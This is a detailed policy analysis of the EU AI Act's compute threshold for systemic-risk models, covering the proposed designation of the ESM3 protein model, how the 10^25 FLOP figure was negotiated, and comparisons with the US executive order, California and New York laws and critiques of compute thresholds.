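ESM3 is a family of protein-design models developed by EvolutionaryScale. Given some of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, it can fill in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that its providers should have the duties of the upper tier because people could misuse such models to develop biological weapons. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present and that designation would be the easiest short-term remedy.

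To argue that ESM3 is dangerous, they use a seven-step model of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and empirically untested, and they cite researchers who think that current biological tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. Their argument gives the Commission a reason to examine ESM3, but the Commission would need stronger evidence for a decision.

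The compute figure also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues write that the smallest ESM3 model, with 1.4 billion parameters, used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through those tokens to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest model, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed about 2.4, so the published figure is probably for that model. This matters because the paper's argument centres on the small model, whose weights anyone can download. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger models only through an API with safety filters.

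Either way, ESM3 is below 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission would have to use Article 51(1)(b) to designate it. But that provision covers only general-purpose AI models, and it is doubtful whether ESM3 is one. The Act requires such models to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues point to Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. All the ESM3 models have more than a billion parameters. They perform several tasks, such as predicting structures and generating new sequences, but all these tasks concern proteins.

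The Commission's 2025 guidelines, however, suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission explains that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of tasks. It lists models trained specifically to model physical systems among its examples of models outside the rules. The largest ESM3 model probably meets the compute criterion but not the language criterion. On the corrected compute figure, the small model meets neither.

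Neither result is final, because the guidelines are not binding and leave room for case-by-case assessment. Qureshi and colleagues also note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. This suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind, but it does not settle whether a model that handles only proteins is general-purpose. The annex could be referring only to models such as large language models, which can process biological sequences too.

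Even if ESM3 counted as general-purpose, the Commission would have to show that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may be among the best models for protein design, but that alone does not make it comparable to a leading language model. A case based on impact, meaning the harm ESM3 could enable, seems more plausible, but the evidence for it is now missing.

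A designation would be legally risky under the current guidelines. The Commission could first revise them, without needing Parliament or the Council, to cover models that perform many tasks within one scientific field. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose. That would solve the problem more directly but take much longer.

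### Use of the power so far

As of late November 2026, more than 15 months after the rules for model providers began to apply, there was no confirmed public report that the Commission had designated a model under Article 51(1)(b), or that a provider had persuaded it to release a model from the tier. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release of 31 July, described the extra duties for the most advanced models and announced that the scientific panel had met, but mentioned no designation.

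Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This list is the authoritative record. A successful rebuttal would be harder to detect, because the model would not be on the list and Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce that it has accepted a provider's arguments.

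## December 2023: the deal and the choice of 10^25

Designation complements an automatic trigger, the compute threshold. At the final trilogue of 6 to 8 December 2023, negotiators set it at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure that the Spanish presidency had sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November. The Commission soon explained why it considered 10^25 appropriate. However, the drafts and official statements from December do not record who asked for the lower figure or what arguments persuaded the others, so explanations of the choice rest partly on inference.

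### Three days of talks

The negotiators dealt with AI models first. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out* reported that they reached a provisional agreement on models on Thursday 7 December, after a 22-hour session. They then turned to prohibited practices and police use of biometric identification, and announced the full deal late on Friday.

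Agence Europe described the agreement on models as close to the Commission's compromise proposal. France, Germany and Italy got the codes they wanted, but only as a supplement to binding duties. Parliament won a requirement that providers in the upper tier report their models' energy consumption.

The threshold became public before the talks ended. On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. Under that document, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as "systemic".

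According to Morrison Foerster's law-firm briefing *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, Parliament and the Council departed from normal practice by agreeing on principles and leaving the wording for later. For models, however, they already had draft articles, which contained the same threshold as the final Act. The threshold could still have changed, since some governments were dissatisfied enough with the rules on models to discuss reopening the talks, according to Genna (2024) in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*. The ambassadors nevertheless approved the text on 2 February 2024, and Parliament approved it on 13 March.

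### The compromise text

Kutterer based her analysis of the deal on a text that the presidency distributed on 7 December and the news outlet Contexte leaked. A version dated 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, has the same threshold and matches her summary of the classification rules. Officials had therefore lowered the threshold either before the talks opened or very early in them. The negotiators may have approved it without a long debate.

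The December text differs from the one in the Council of the European Union's 28 November note in several other ways that affect the upper tier.

| Point | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| What counts towards it | The amount of compute used for training | The cumulative amount of compute used for training |
| Later changes to the threshold | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |
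| Notification deadline | Two weeks after the model meets the test | Two weeks after the model meets the test or it becomes known that it will |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All providers | Providers in the upper tier |
| Duties to do adversarial testing and track energy use | Not among the listed duties | Providers in the upper tier |

The upper tier thus became larger and more demanding, while ordinary providers no longer had to evaluate their models. The December text also exempted most open-source models from the Act, but not those in the upper tier. In November the presidency had only asked governments whether they could accept such an exemption. Which side of the threshold a provider was on therefore mattered more than it would have under the earlier draft.

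The drafters were evidently working quickly. In December they removed market reach, which had been point (b) in November, as a separate way into the tier, and moved the phrase about it into the definition of systemic risk. The clause on individual decisions became the new point (b) but still referred to "points a) and b)", and so partly to itself. The ambassadors' version in *Classification of general purpose AI models as general purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) shows that by February they had corrected the cross-reference and given the decision to the Commission instead of the AI Office.

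### Article 51(2) and recital 111

Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of compute used for its training" is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations. Genna quotes these words from the text in circulation in April 2024, before its official publication, and they match the December draft.

Under recital 111, "cumulative" covers the computation for all activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A provider that counts only the main training run could therefore underestimate its total.

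Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. To produce some of the training data, it has another model with 400 billion parameters write 2.5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That brings the total to exactly 10^25 FLOP, which isn't "greater than" the threshold. Fine-tuning, at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP and takes the model over it. Under the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the model would have been a fifth below the threshold.

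Under Article 51(2), a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, whereas Recital 111 describes a presumption that it belongs to the systemic-risk tier. For most providers the result is the same, because Article 51(1) puts models with high-impact capabilities in that tier. The difference matters more if, as Hacker and colleagues think, a model must also present a systemic risk. In that case the recital helps the Commission, though it is not binding.

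Genna describes the compute test as a simple presumption that the Commission can overcome "both positively and negatively", at its discretion. The positive case presumably means designating a model below the threshold, but Article 51(2) creates no presumption about such models for the Commission to overcome.

### Compute as the automatic test

The Commission explained why it used compute in a question-and-answer document, whose 11 December version is reproduced in EuPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Commission called FLOP "a first proxy for model capabilities" and said that models trained with more compute tend to be more powerful. It expected the threshold to change as methods for measuring capabilities improved.

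Compute also had practical advantages. The Commission did not list these among its reasons, but the drafters made use of them.

One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training ends, unlike benchmark scores or user numbers. Under the December addition to the notification deadline, the two weeks can start once it becomes known that a model will meet the test. This addition is useful only if providers can predict that a model will do so.

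Compute is also a single number, while the co-rapporteurs' four criteria would have needed a rule for weighing them against each other. Genna adds that lawmakers found it easier to set parameters for the DSA because they knew the market for online platforms fairly well, whereas in AI even the main companies and their effect on the market were new.

Developers also have the figure already, because they must plan and pay for the computation. An annex to the December text required every provider, including those in the lower tier, to document the computational resources used for training, for instance the number of FLOP. The AI Office could ask for this documentation, which gave it a way to check on providers that had not notified it. But the records belong to the companies, and OpenAI had not published the training compute of GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate it, even though GPT-4 was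 the most prominent example of a model above the threshold.

The other criteria remained in the law with less effect, mostly in the annex for decisions about individual models. That annex also lists compute, which officials may estimate from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still use the size of the training run as a reason to designate the model.

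The same annex mentions "state-of-the-art thresholds" for each modality (each kind of input and output, such as text or images). The drafters may have expected that a figure derived from language models would not suit every other kind of model, but they set only one compute threshold for all models.

### GPT-4 and Gemini

The best-documented explanation for 10^25 is that it separated the leading models of late 2023 from the rest. In the questions and answers that EuPC reproduces, the Commission wrote that the threshold captured the most advanced general-purpose models of the time, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It argued that extra duties for the providers of such models were reasonable because people did not yet understand the models' capabilities well enough.

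Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, also had GPT-4 in mind. *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023), published on the night of the deal, summarised the rules for models under the heading "Large AI Models (e.g. GPT4)".

Commission officials were more guarded when they briefed journalists on Monday 11 December. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which apparently drew on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that they indicated they had chosen the criterion to include important generative models. They did not discuss whether it applied to any existing model, although the written answers from the same day named two, and said that companies were "best placed to make this assessment". The officials may simply have been cautious, since neither OpenAI nor Google had published the figures needed to check whether the criterion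 applied.

The Commission gave these explanations after the deal to show why 10^25 was an appropriate threshold, which is slightly different from explaining how the negotiators arrived at it. The Commission had guided the compromise, so its account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it also had an interest in making the figure look principled. Techzine's report of the briefing comes closer to a statement of purpose, but it is a second-hand paraphrase.

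The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports the choice of 10^25, because the best model at any time meets it automatically. In December 2023, a threshold of 10^26 would probably have been higher than the training compute of any existing model, so the presumption would have applied to none of the models that met the definition. A threshold of 10^25 brought the presumption into line with the definition.

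The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a later set of questions and answers, similarly refers to "the threshold reflecting the state of the art". In October 2023, however, the presidency had wanted to base the figure on the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, whereas the December justification refers to models that already existed. If 10^26 was a forecast, this change could by itself explain the lower number, but the presidency never described 10^26 as a forecast.

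### What each threshold would have covered

The table compares models from 2023 and shows how much depended on the choice between 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. For the closed models, it relies on the Commission's answers and on *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023). Hacker, a law professor who later co-wrote the 2026 paper on systemic risk, wrote the statement two days after the deal. He drew on a study by The Future Society and presented his sorting of the models as accurate to the best of his knowledge.

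For models with published sizes, the table uses the usual formula. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion.

| Model | Basis for sorting | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Commission and Hacker | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
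| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | Commission ("likely") and Hacker ("potentially") | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | Hacker | Yes | No | No |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Hacker | Yes | No | No |
| Bard (Google's chatbot) | Hacker | Yes | No | No |
| Falcon 180B | About 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | About 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | No | No | No |
| Luminous Supreme (Aleph Alpha) | 70 billion parameters | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No |
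| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | 7.3 billion parameters | Almost certainly not | No | No |

The table uses the size of the two European models to estimate how many training tokens each would have needed to reach a given amount of compute. Luminous Supreme has as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model and would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, somewhat more than Meta used to train that model. Mistral 7B would have needed about 23 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP and about 230 trillion to reach 10^25.

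The entries for GPT-4 and Gemini in the last column are also inferences. At 40 per cent of their full speed, 25,000 A100 chips would take about five weeks to perform 10^25 operations and about a year to perform 10^26. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is therefore unlikely to have used as much as 10^26. The argument for Gemini is less direct. The Commission was not certain that Gemini had passed even 10^25, and it would hardly have had this doubt if Gemini had used ten times that amount.

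On this sorting, a threshold of 10^24 would have covered six of the nine models, 10^25 would probably have covered two, and 10^26 would have covered none. Hacker thought one or two other models might also have passed 10^25, and he wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24. The pattern fits the Commission's explanation well, but it supports 10^25 only as an order of magnitude, because a somewhat higher or lower figure might have sorted the models the same way. The exact number was probably chosen for convenience, since powers of ten are easy to remember and nobody had precise compute figures for the models that mattered.

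### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Another explanation is that negotiators wanted the threshold to exclude European developers, especially Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023), an overview by the law firm Bird & Bird, noted that the threshold covered only the largest language models, "thus (intentionally?) favouring the smaller European models", but gave no evidence of intent.

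There was certainly a motive. Bloomberg's *Here's How the EU Will Regulate Advanced AI Models Like ChatGPT* (2023) described French and German fears that too much regulation could kill off these two companies. Breton wrote that negotiators had "carefully calibrated" the approach to avoid an excessive burden, though he mentioned neither the companies nor the number. However, according to Techzine, officials said at the 11 December briefing that "the rules were not written with certain companies in mind". This is weak evidence, because they would probably have said so whether or not it was true.

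Early on Saturday, Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who represented the presidency, said that Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls for now because it was still in the research and development phase, Bloomberg reported. This is a first-hand statement that a European company would probably be spared the controls, but her reason was not the compute threshold. Her reason is also puzzling, because Mistral had released Mistral 7B for anyone to download in September. The small size of Mistral's models and the open-source exemption would have been better explanations.

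The table also counts against a simple version of this explanation. A threshold of 10^24 would probably have excluded both companies' existing models too, so protecting those models did not require 10^25. And if shielding European companies had been the main aim, negotiators could have kept 10^26. Lowering the threshold made a future French or German model more likely to enter the upper tier.

A more plausible version concerns the next generation of models. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $700,000 in rented chips, so an ambitious start-up could expect to exceed 10^24 FLOP soon. A threshold of 10^25 would not cover the start-up until it trained a model on the scale of GPT-4. Worries about Mistral and Aleph Alpha may therefore help explain why negotiators did not go below 10^25, but they do not explain the drop from 10^26.

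### A bargain over the number

The threshold's drop from 10^26 to 10^25 in the eight days between the two drafts is the main evidence that the figure was a compromise. A lower threshold covers more models, which suited Parliament because it had originally wanted binding duties for all foundation models. The governments most opposed to regulation had reason to prefer a higher one.

Other changes in the same period look like parts of a trade. Providers in the lower tier no longer had to evaluate their models, and most open-source developers got an exemption, which helped smaller European companies. Parliament got more duties for the upper tier and its preferred method, delegated acts, for later changes to the threshold. Negotiators could well have traded a lower threshold for lighter rules below it. However, none of the drafts links these changes, and officials may have made them for separate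 reasons.

It is less clear that 10^25 was a midpoint between a higher and a lower proposal. The presidency's November draft contains the higher figure, 10^26, but no comparable draft contains 10^24, and Hacker called for that figure after the deal. Negotiators may have discussed 10^24 in private, but they could equally have started from 10^26 and lowered the threshold until it covered GPT-4.

The leading negotiators' public remarks do little to explain the choice of 10^25. None of them mentioned the compute threshold in the comments that IAPP collected after the deal. Artigas spoke of an "extremely delicate balance" between innovation and rights, Benifei stressed correct implementation, and Tudorache said that the Act protected smaller businesses.

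These explanations are compatible. Both sides could have accepted a threshold that covered GPT-4 but not Mistral's models, each for its own reasons. The evidence is strongest for the aim of covering the leading models, since the Commission stated it in writing and it explains the direction of the change. It is plausible that negotiators traded the threshold against the duties in the lower tier. Protecting European developers had clear political support, but there is little evidence that it determined the number.

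### A provisional figure

Negotiators also had less reason to argue over the exact number because they did not expect it to last. In recital 111 they called it an "initial threshold" and provided for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improved. In its December 2023 answers, reproduced by EuPC, the Commission likewise wrote that models above 10^25 FLOP counted as systemic "for now" and that the figure could be raised or lowered.

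It would make sense to raise the threshold if the leading models used far more compute and 10^25 no longer distinguished them from the rest, or to lower it if better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Both can happen at once, and the recital does not settle which should take priority.

The Commission's answers were not entirely clear about who would change the threshold. They gave the task to the AI Office in one place and referred to a delegated act in another. Under the December draft, only the Commission could adopt a delegated act, and it was not required to. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the final Article 51(3) as requiring the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary.

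## 10^25 and the US executive order's 10^26

On 30 October 2023, a little over five weeks before the EU deal, President Biden signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to make developers report on their most powerful AI models. The order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU Act, and required much less of the companies above it than the Act does.

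### The order's interim figures

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), applied the reporting rules to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre whose machines are linked at over 100 gigabits per second and can in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

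The thresholds for models count total operations, while the limit for clusters is in operations per second. A cluster at the limit would need about 50,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running at low precision. At full speed it would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would take about a month. The limit therefore covered sites where a company could train a model above the main threshold in a reasonable time. Owners had to report where such a cluster was and how much computing power it had, even if nobody had trained a large model on it. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models above 10^26 on clusters of this size.

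The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. The largest ESM3 protein model, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded it by roughly a factor of ten. The order gave no reason for the lower figure, but its definitions listed biological weapons among the main dangers.

All these figures were to apply only until Commerce defined its own "technical conditions" for models and clusters, and the order set no deadline for that. Commerce was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence before defining the conditions, and then update them regularly. It could have replaced 10^26 without asking Congress, whereas the European Commission needs a delegated act to change 10^25, and Parliament and the Council can object to it.

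The order's wording is further evidence that it influenced the EU's drafts. It defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. The Spanish presidency used the same unusual phrase in its draft of 28 November, which contained the 10^26 threshold, so its drafters had probably read the order.

### What crossing each line meant

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
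|---|---|---|
| General threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^25 floating-point operations |
| Effect of crossing it | A duty to report | A presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider may contest |
| Main duties | Tell the government about training plans, security measures, who holds the model's weights, and test results | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
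| Models below the line | Commerce could change the conditions | The Commission can designate individual models |
| Models above it in late 2023 | Probably none | GPT-4 and probably Gemini |

The American duties were mainly to report information. Companies had to share the results of red-team tests. Until NIST, the government's standards institute, issued guidance, this covered any tests a company had chosen to run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting rules did not require a company to run those tests or to fix what it found, whereas the EU Act requires a provider to do both.

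The order's 10^26 was not a rebuttable presumption like the Act's 10^25. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by capability, as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. But the interim rule covered "any model" above the compute figure, and the order gave companies no procedure for showing that theirs was harmless. This was probably acceptable because the duty was only to report. Classification has greater consequences for a European provider, so the right to contest it matters more.

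The two regimes treat safeguards similarly. A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, and in 2025 the European Commission ruled out safeguards as an argument for leaving the upper tier.

The executive order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The EU Act, read literally, counts only floating-point operations, so it leaves out any training arithmetic that developers do with integers to save time and money.

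### What a factor of ten costs

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, a short essay by Jack Clark from March 2024, converted the two thresholds into dollars. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies likely to be subject to such rules, so he had a stake in them and a good idea of what training costs.

He assumed that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour each, a price that includes a bulk discount, and trains a standard large generative model. The chips use 8-bit numbers, at which each can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. (The data sheet gives nearly double that, but the higher figure depends on a technique that developers generally don't use in training.) Clark also assumed that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The calculation for 10^25 is then:

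- operations per chip per hour: 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18
- chip-hours needed: 10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 3.47 million
- rental cost: 3.47 million × $2 ≈ $6.94 million
- with a margin of one half for bugs, hardware problems and other mistakes: $6.94 million × 1.5 ≈ $10.4 million

For 10^26 every step after the first is ten times larger, and the total is about $104 million.

These figures depend on the choice of chip. Clark repeated the calculation for 10^26 with the older A100, assuming 60 per cent of maximum speed and a price of 80 cents an hour, and got $119 million before any margin. Adding the same margin as before gives about $178 million, or $18 million for 10^25. An H100 is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so a developer using 16-bit numbers would pay roughly twice Clark's main estimates. "About $10 million" and "about $100 million" are therefore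 close to the lowest realistic prices in early 2024.

Clark used the estimates to predict that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. He thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. His European example was Mistral Large, which Mistral AI released in February 2024. He guessed that it had cost more than $10 million to train. If he was right, Mistral, the company France had most wanted to protect, may have crossed the threshold less than three months after the deal.

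The argument has a gap, because a company can spend $10 million without performing 10^25 operations. A developer with older chips or an inefficient set-up could spend $15 million and stay below the threshold. Still, $10 million was a modest sum for a well-funded start-up even in 2024, and the number of models above 10^25 has since grown, as Clark expected.

### One line at the frontier, one above it

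In late 2023 the most advanced models probably fell between the two thresholds. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, put the cost of training a foundation model at tens of millions of dollars in an annotated copy of the order. At Clark's prices, that buys more than 10^25 operations but fewer than 10^26. Clark thought a few companies had probably spent $100 million on one run, but on A100s that sum would not have bought 10^26 operations even if nothing had gone wrong.

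The EU's threshold is close to the training compute of the best models of the time, so every developer that catches up with GPT-4's training compute crosses it, even if the leaders have moved well ahead. As more developers do so, the Commission has to raise the threshold or supervise a growing group.

The order's reporting rules applied to the next generation of general models, not existing ones. Companies had to report once they showed an intent to develop a potential dual-use model, so the government could learn about a training run above 10^26 operations before it began. A company with no such plans had nothing to report about its models, and the rules produced little information about models already in use.

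The US order set the higher threshold but imposed the lighter duties. This may seem odd, since a government could reasonably require reporting from many developers and reserve more burdensome duties for a few. Part of the explanation is that the EU also has a lower tier, in which providers of ordinary general-purpose models must document their work, while the order's reporting rules had no equivalent. The legal basis probably mattered too. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defence, which is easier to invoke for a few exceptionally powerful models than for a whole industry.

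A threshold ten times higher also postpones the ageing problem only briefly. If the leading developers quadruple their training compute every year, they go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. In October 2025, two years after the order, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other large developers to follow soon. Relative to the largest models, 10^26 was by then roughly where 10^25 had been in December 2023.

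### 10^26 in state law

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's duties for model providers did not apply until that August, so companies never had to comply with both regimes at once. But state legislators had already taken up the order's 10^26 threshold.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The two conditions look like the same test stated twice, but they are not quite equivalent. On Clark's assumptions, a run of exactly 10^26 without any mishaps costs about $69 million, and a developer would have to reach 1.44 × 10^26 to spend $100 million. Each fall in chip prices would have raised the effective threshold further. (The bill used average cloud prices,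 which were probably higher than Clark's bulk rate, so the gap may have been smaller at first.)

SB 53, the law that California did pass, has no cost test. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Unlike the EU's recital 111, the definition does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

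Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish basic information about it when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state of California, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models. The EU's upper tier has no revenue condition, so a company with little revenue would have the full set of duties there but only the basic ones in California.

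The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is almost identical to California's, but New York's original definition was different. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning models trained on its outputs. An amendment of 27 March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation rule and adopted California's revenue limit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

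In California, only the legislature can change the figure. Starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. Under SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third as long as developers keep their compute figures secret.

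The department will also have to consider risky models that fall below the 10^26 threshold. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of DeepSeek's 2025 models, which were below it even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

California may also make developers' duties much stricter. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of 18 November, the state government recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing both during training and after release, and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model. If the legislature adopts these proposals, developers in California will have duties that go beyond reporting. The shutdown power and mandatory outside testing resemble what the Spanish presidency proposed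 for the EU in October 2023.

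## Early criticism of the threshold, and the replies

Legislators in Brussels, Washington and several US states chose training compute, but companies and researchers had been objecting to compute thresholds since October 2023. Some critics said compute does not measure risk. Others pointed out that developers can make a model more capable in ways that hardly affect its training compute. Either objection, if correct, counts against any compute threshold. The argument that better algorithms will make the figure obsolete applies to any fixed threshold, while the complaint that 10^25 was too high concerns only the number.

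### Compute as a measure of risk

The European AI Forum claimed in its statement of 24 October 2023 with Aleph Alpha and two other companies that the number of training operations has no effect on the risk a model poses. It also saw no correlation between compute and capabilities, except that a model trained with more compute may be large. This was an overstatement, given the scaling laws already published. The Forum also wrote that FLOP generally relate to CPUs, the main processors of ordinary computers, and not to GPUs, but developers train large language models mostly on GPUs and similar chips.

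Google made the argument more carefully in its paper of the same month. It conceded some link between compute and capability, but pointed to small models such as Mistral 7B that performed surprisingly well. Its LoRA example was weaker. Google cited LoRA as a way to maintain performance with fewer FLOP, but LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning and does little to reduce those needed for the main training run. Google's best-known example was a pair of models with equal compute but unequal safeguards, which a compute threshold treats alike.

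Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the language model developer Cohere, published the most detailed criticism in July 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers had learned to get more capability from the same amount of compute. For example, if removing duplicates and poor material halves the size of a dataset without hurting the model, it also halves the training compute.

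Her evidence includes a public ranking of open models, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Over two years, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Falcon 180B, for instance, scored far below Meta's Llama 3 8B. These comparisons use parameter count, but the Falcon example also holds for compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the figure for Falcon 180B.

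Hooker also argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can know whether a threshold is in the right place. She found no justification for 10^25 or 10^26 in the policies that adopted them. That is true of the legal texts, though the Commission had said in December 2023 that 10^25 captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini. That explanation identifies the models the threshold was meant to cover but is not evidence that risk rises sharply at 10^25.

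*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a reply from the AI news site Transformer, concedes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. But it argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. Hooker's examples, Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B, don't contradict this, because neither was close to the best models of its time. DeepSeek-V3 is a better counterexample, since it competed with leading models in late 2024 but was trained with only about a third of the threshold compute. Surprises among weaker models therefore do little to undermine a compute threshold, but it has a problem if models near the top start to fall below it.

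### A test of who gets examined

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in 2024. They thought her essay raised relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. They cite her when they call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and they agree with her that it should not determine which safety measures a company must take. They disagree with her about whether a crude proxy is good enough for choosing which models to examine.

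They argue that it is, if the regulator matches the duties to the quality of the measure. Crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and a risk assessment. The results should then determine whether the company needs further safeguards, and the company should be able to drop any interim precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Koessler and colleagues likewise write that a regulator should not use compute to set the conditions for allowing a risky activity.

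This also answers Google's example. Both developers would have to evaluate their models, and the careful one would already have done much of that work. The regulator would learn from the examination how their safeguards differ, so the threshold does not have to reflect that difference.

Other regulators also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which makes a full ecological risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant has passed a certain level. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers of Hooker's case, contrasted compute thresholds with the threshold for low birth weight, which it said has a clear and direct relationship with harm. But doctors use low birth weight much as Heim and Koessler would use compute. They look more closely at a baby below the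 threshold, who may be perfectly healthy.

As a first filter, compute has some practical advantages over better measures of risk. Cloud companies can help verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold does not cover most universities and small companies.

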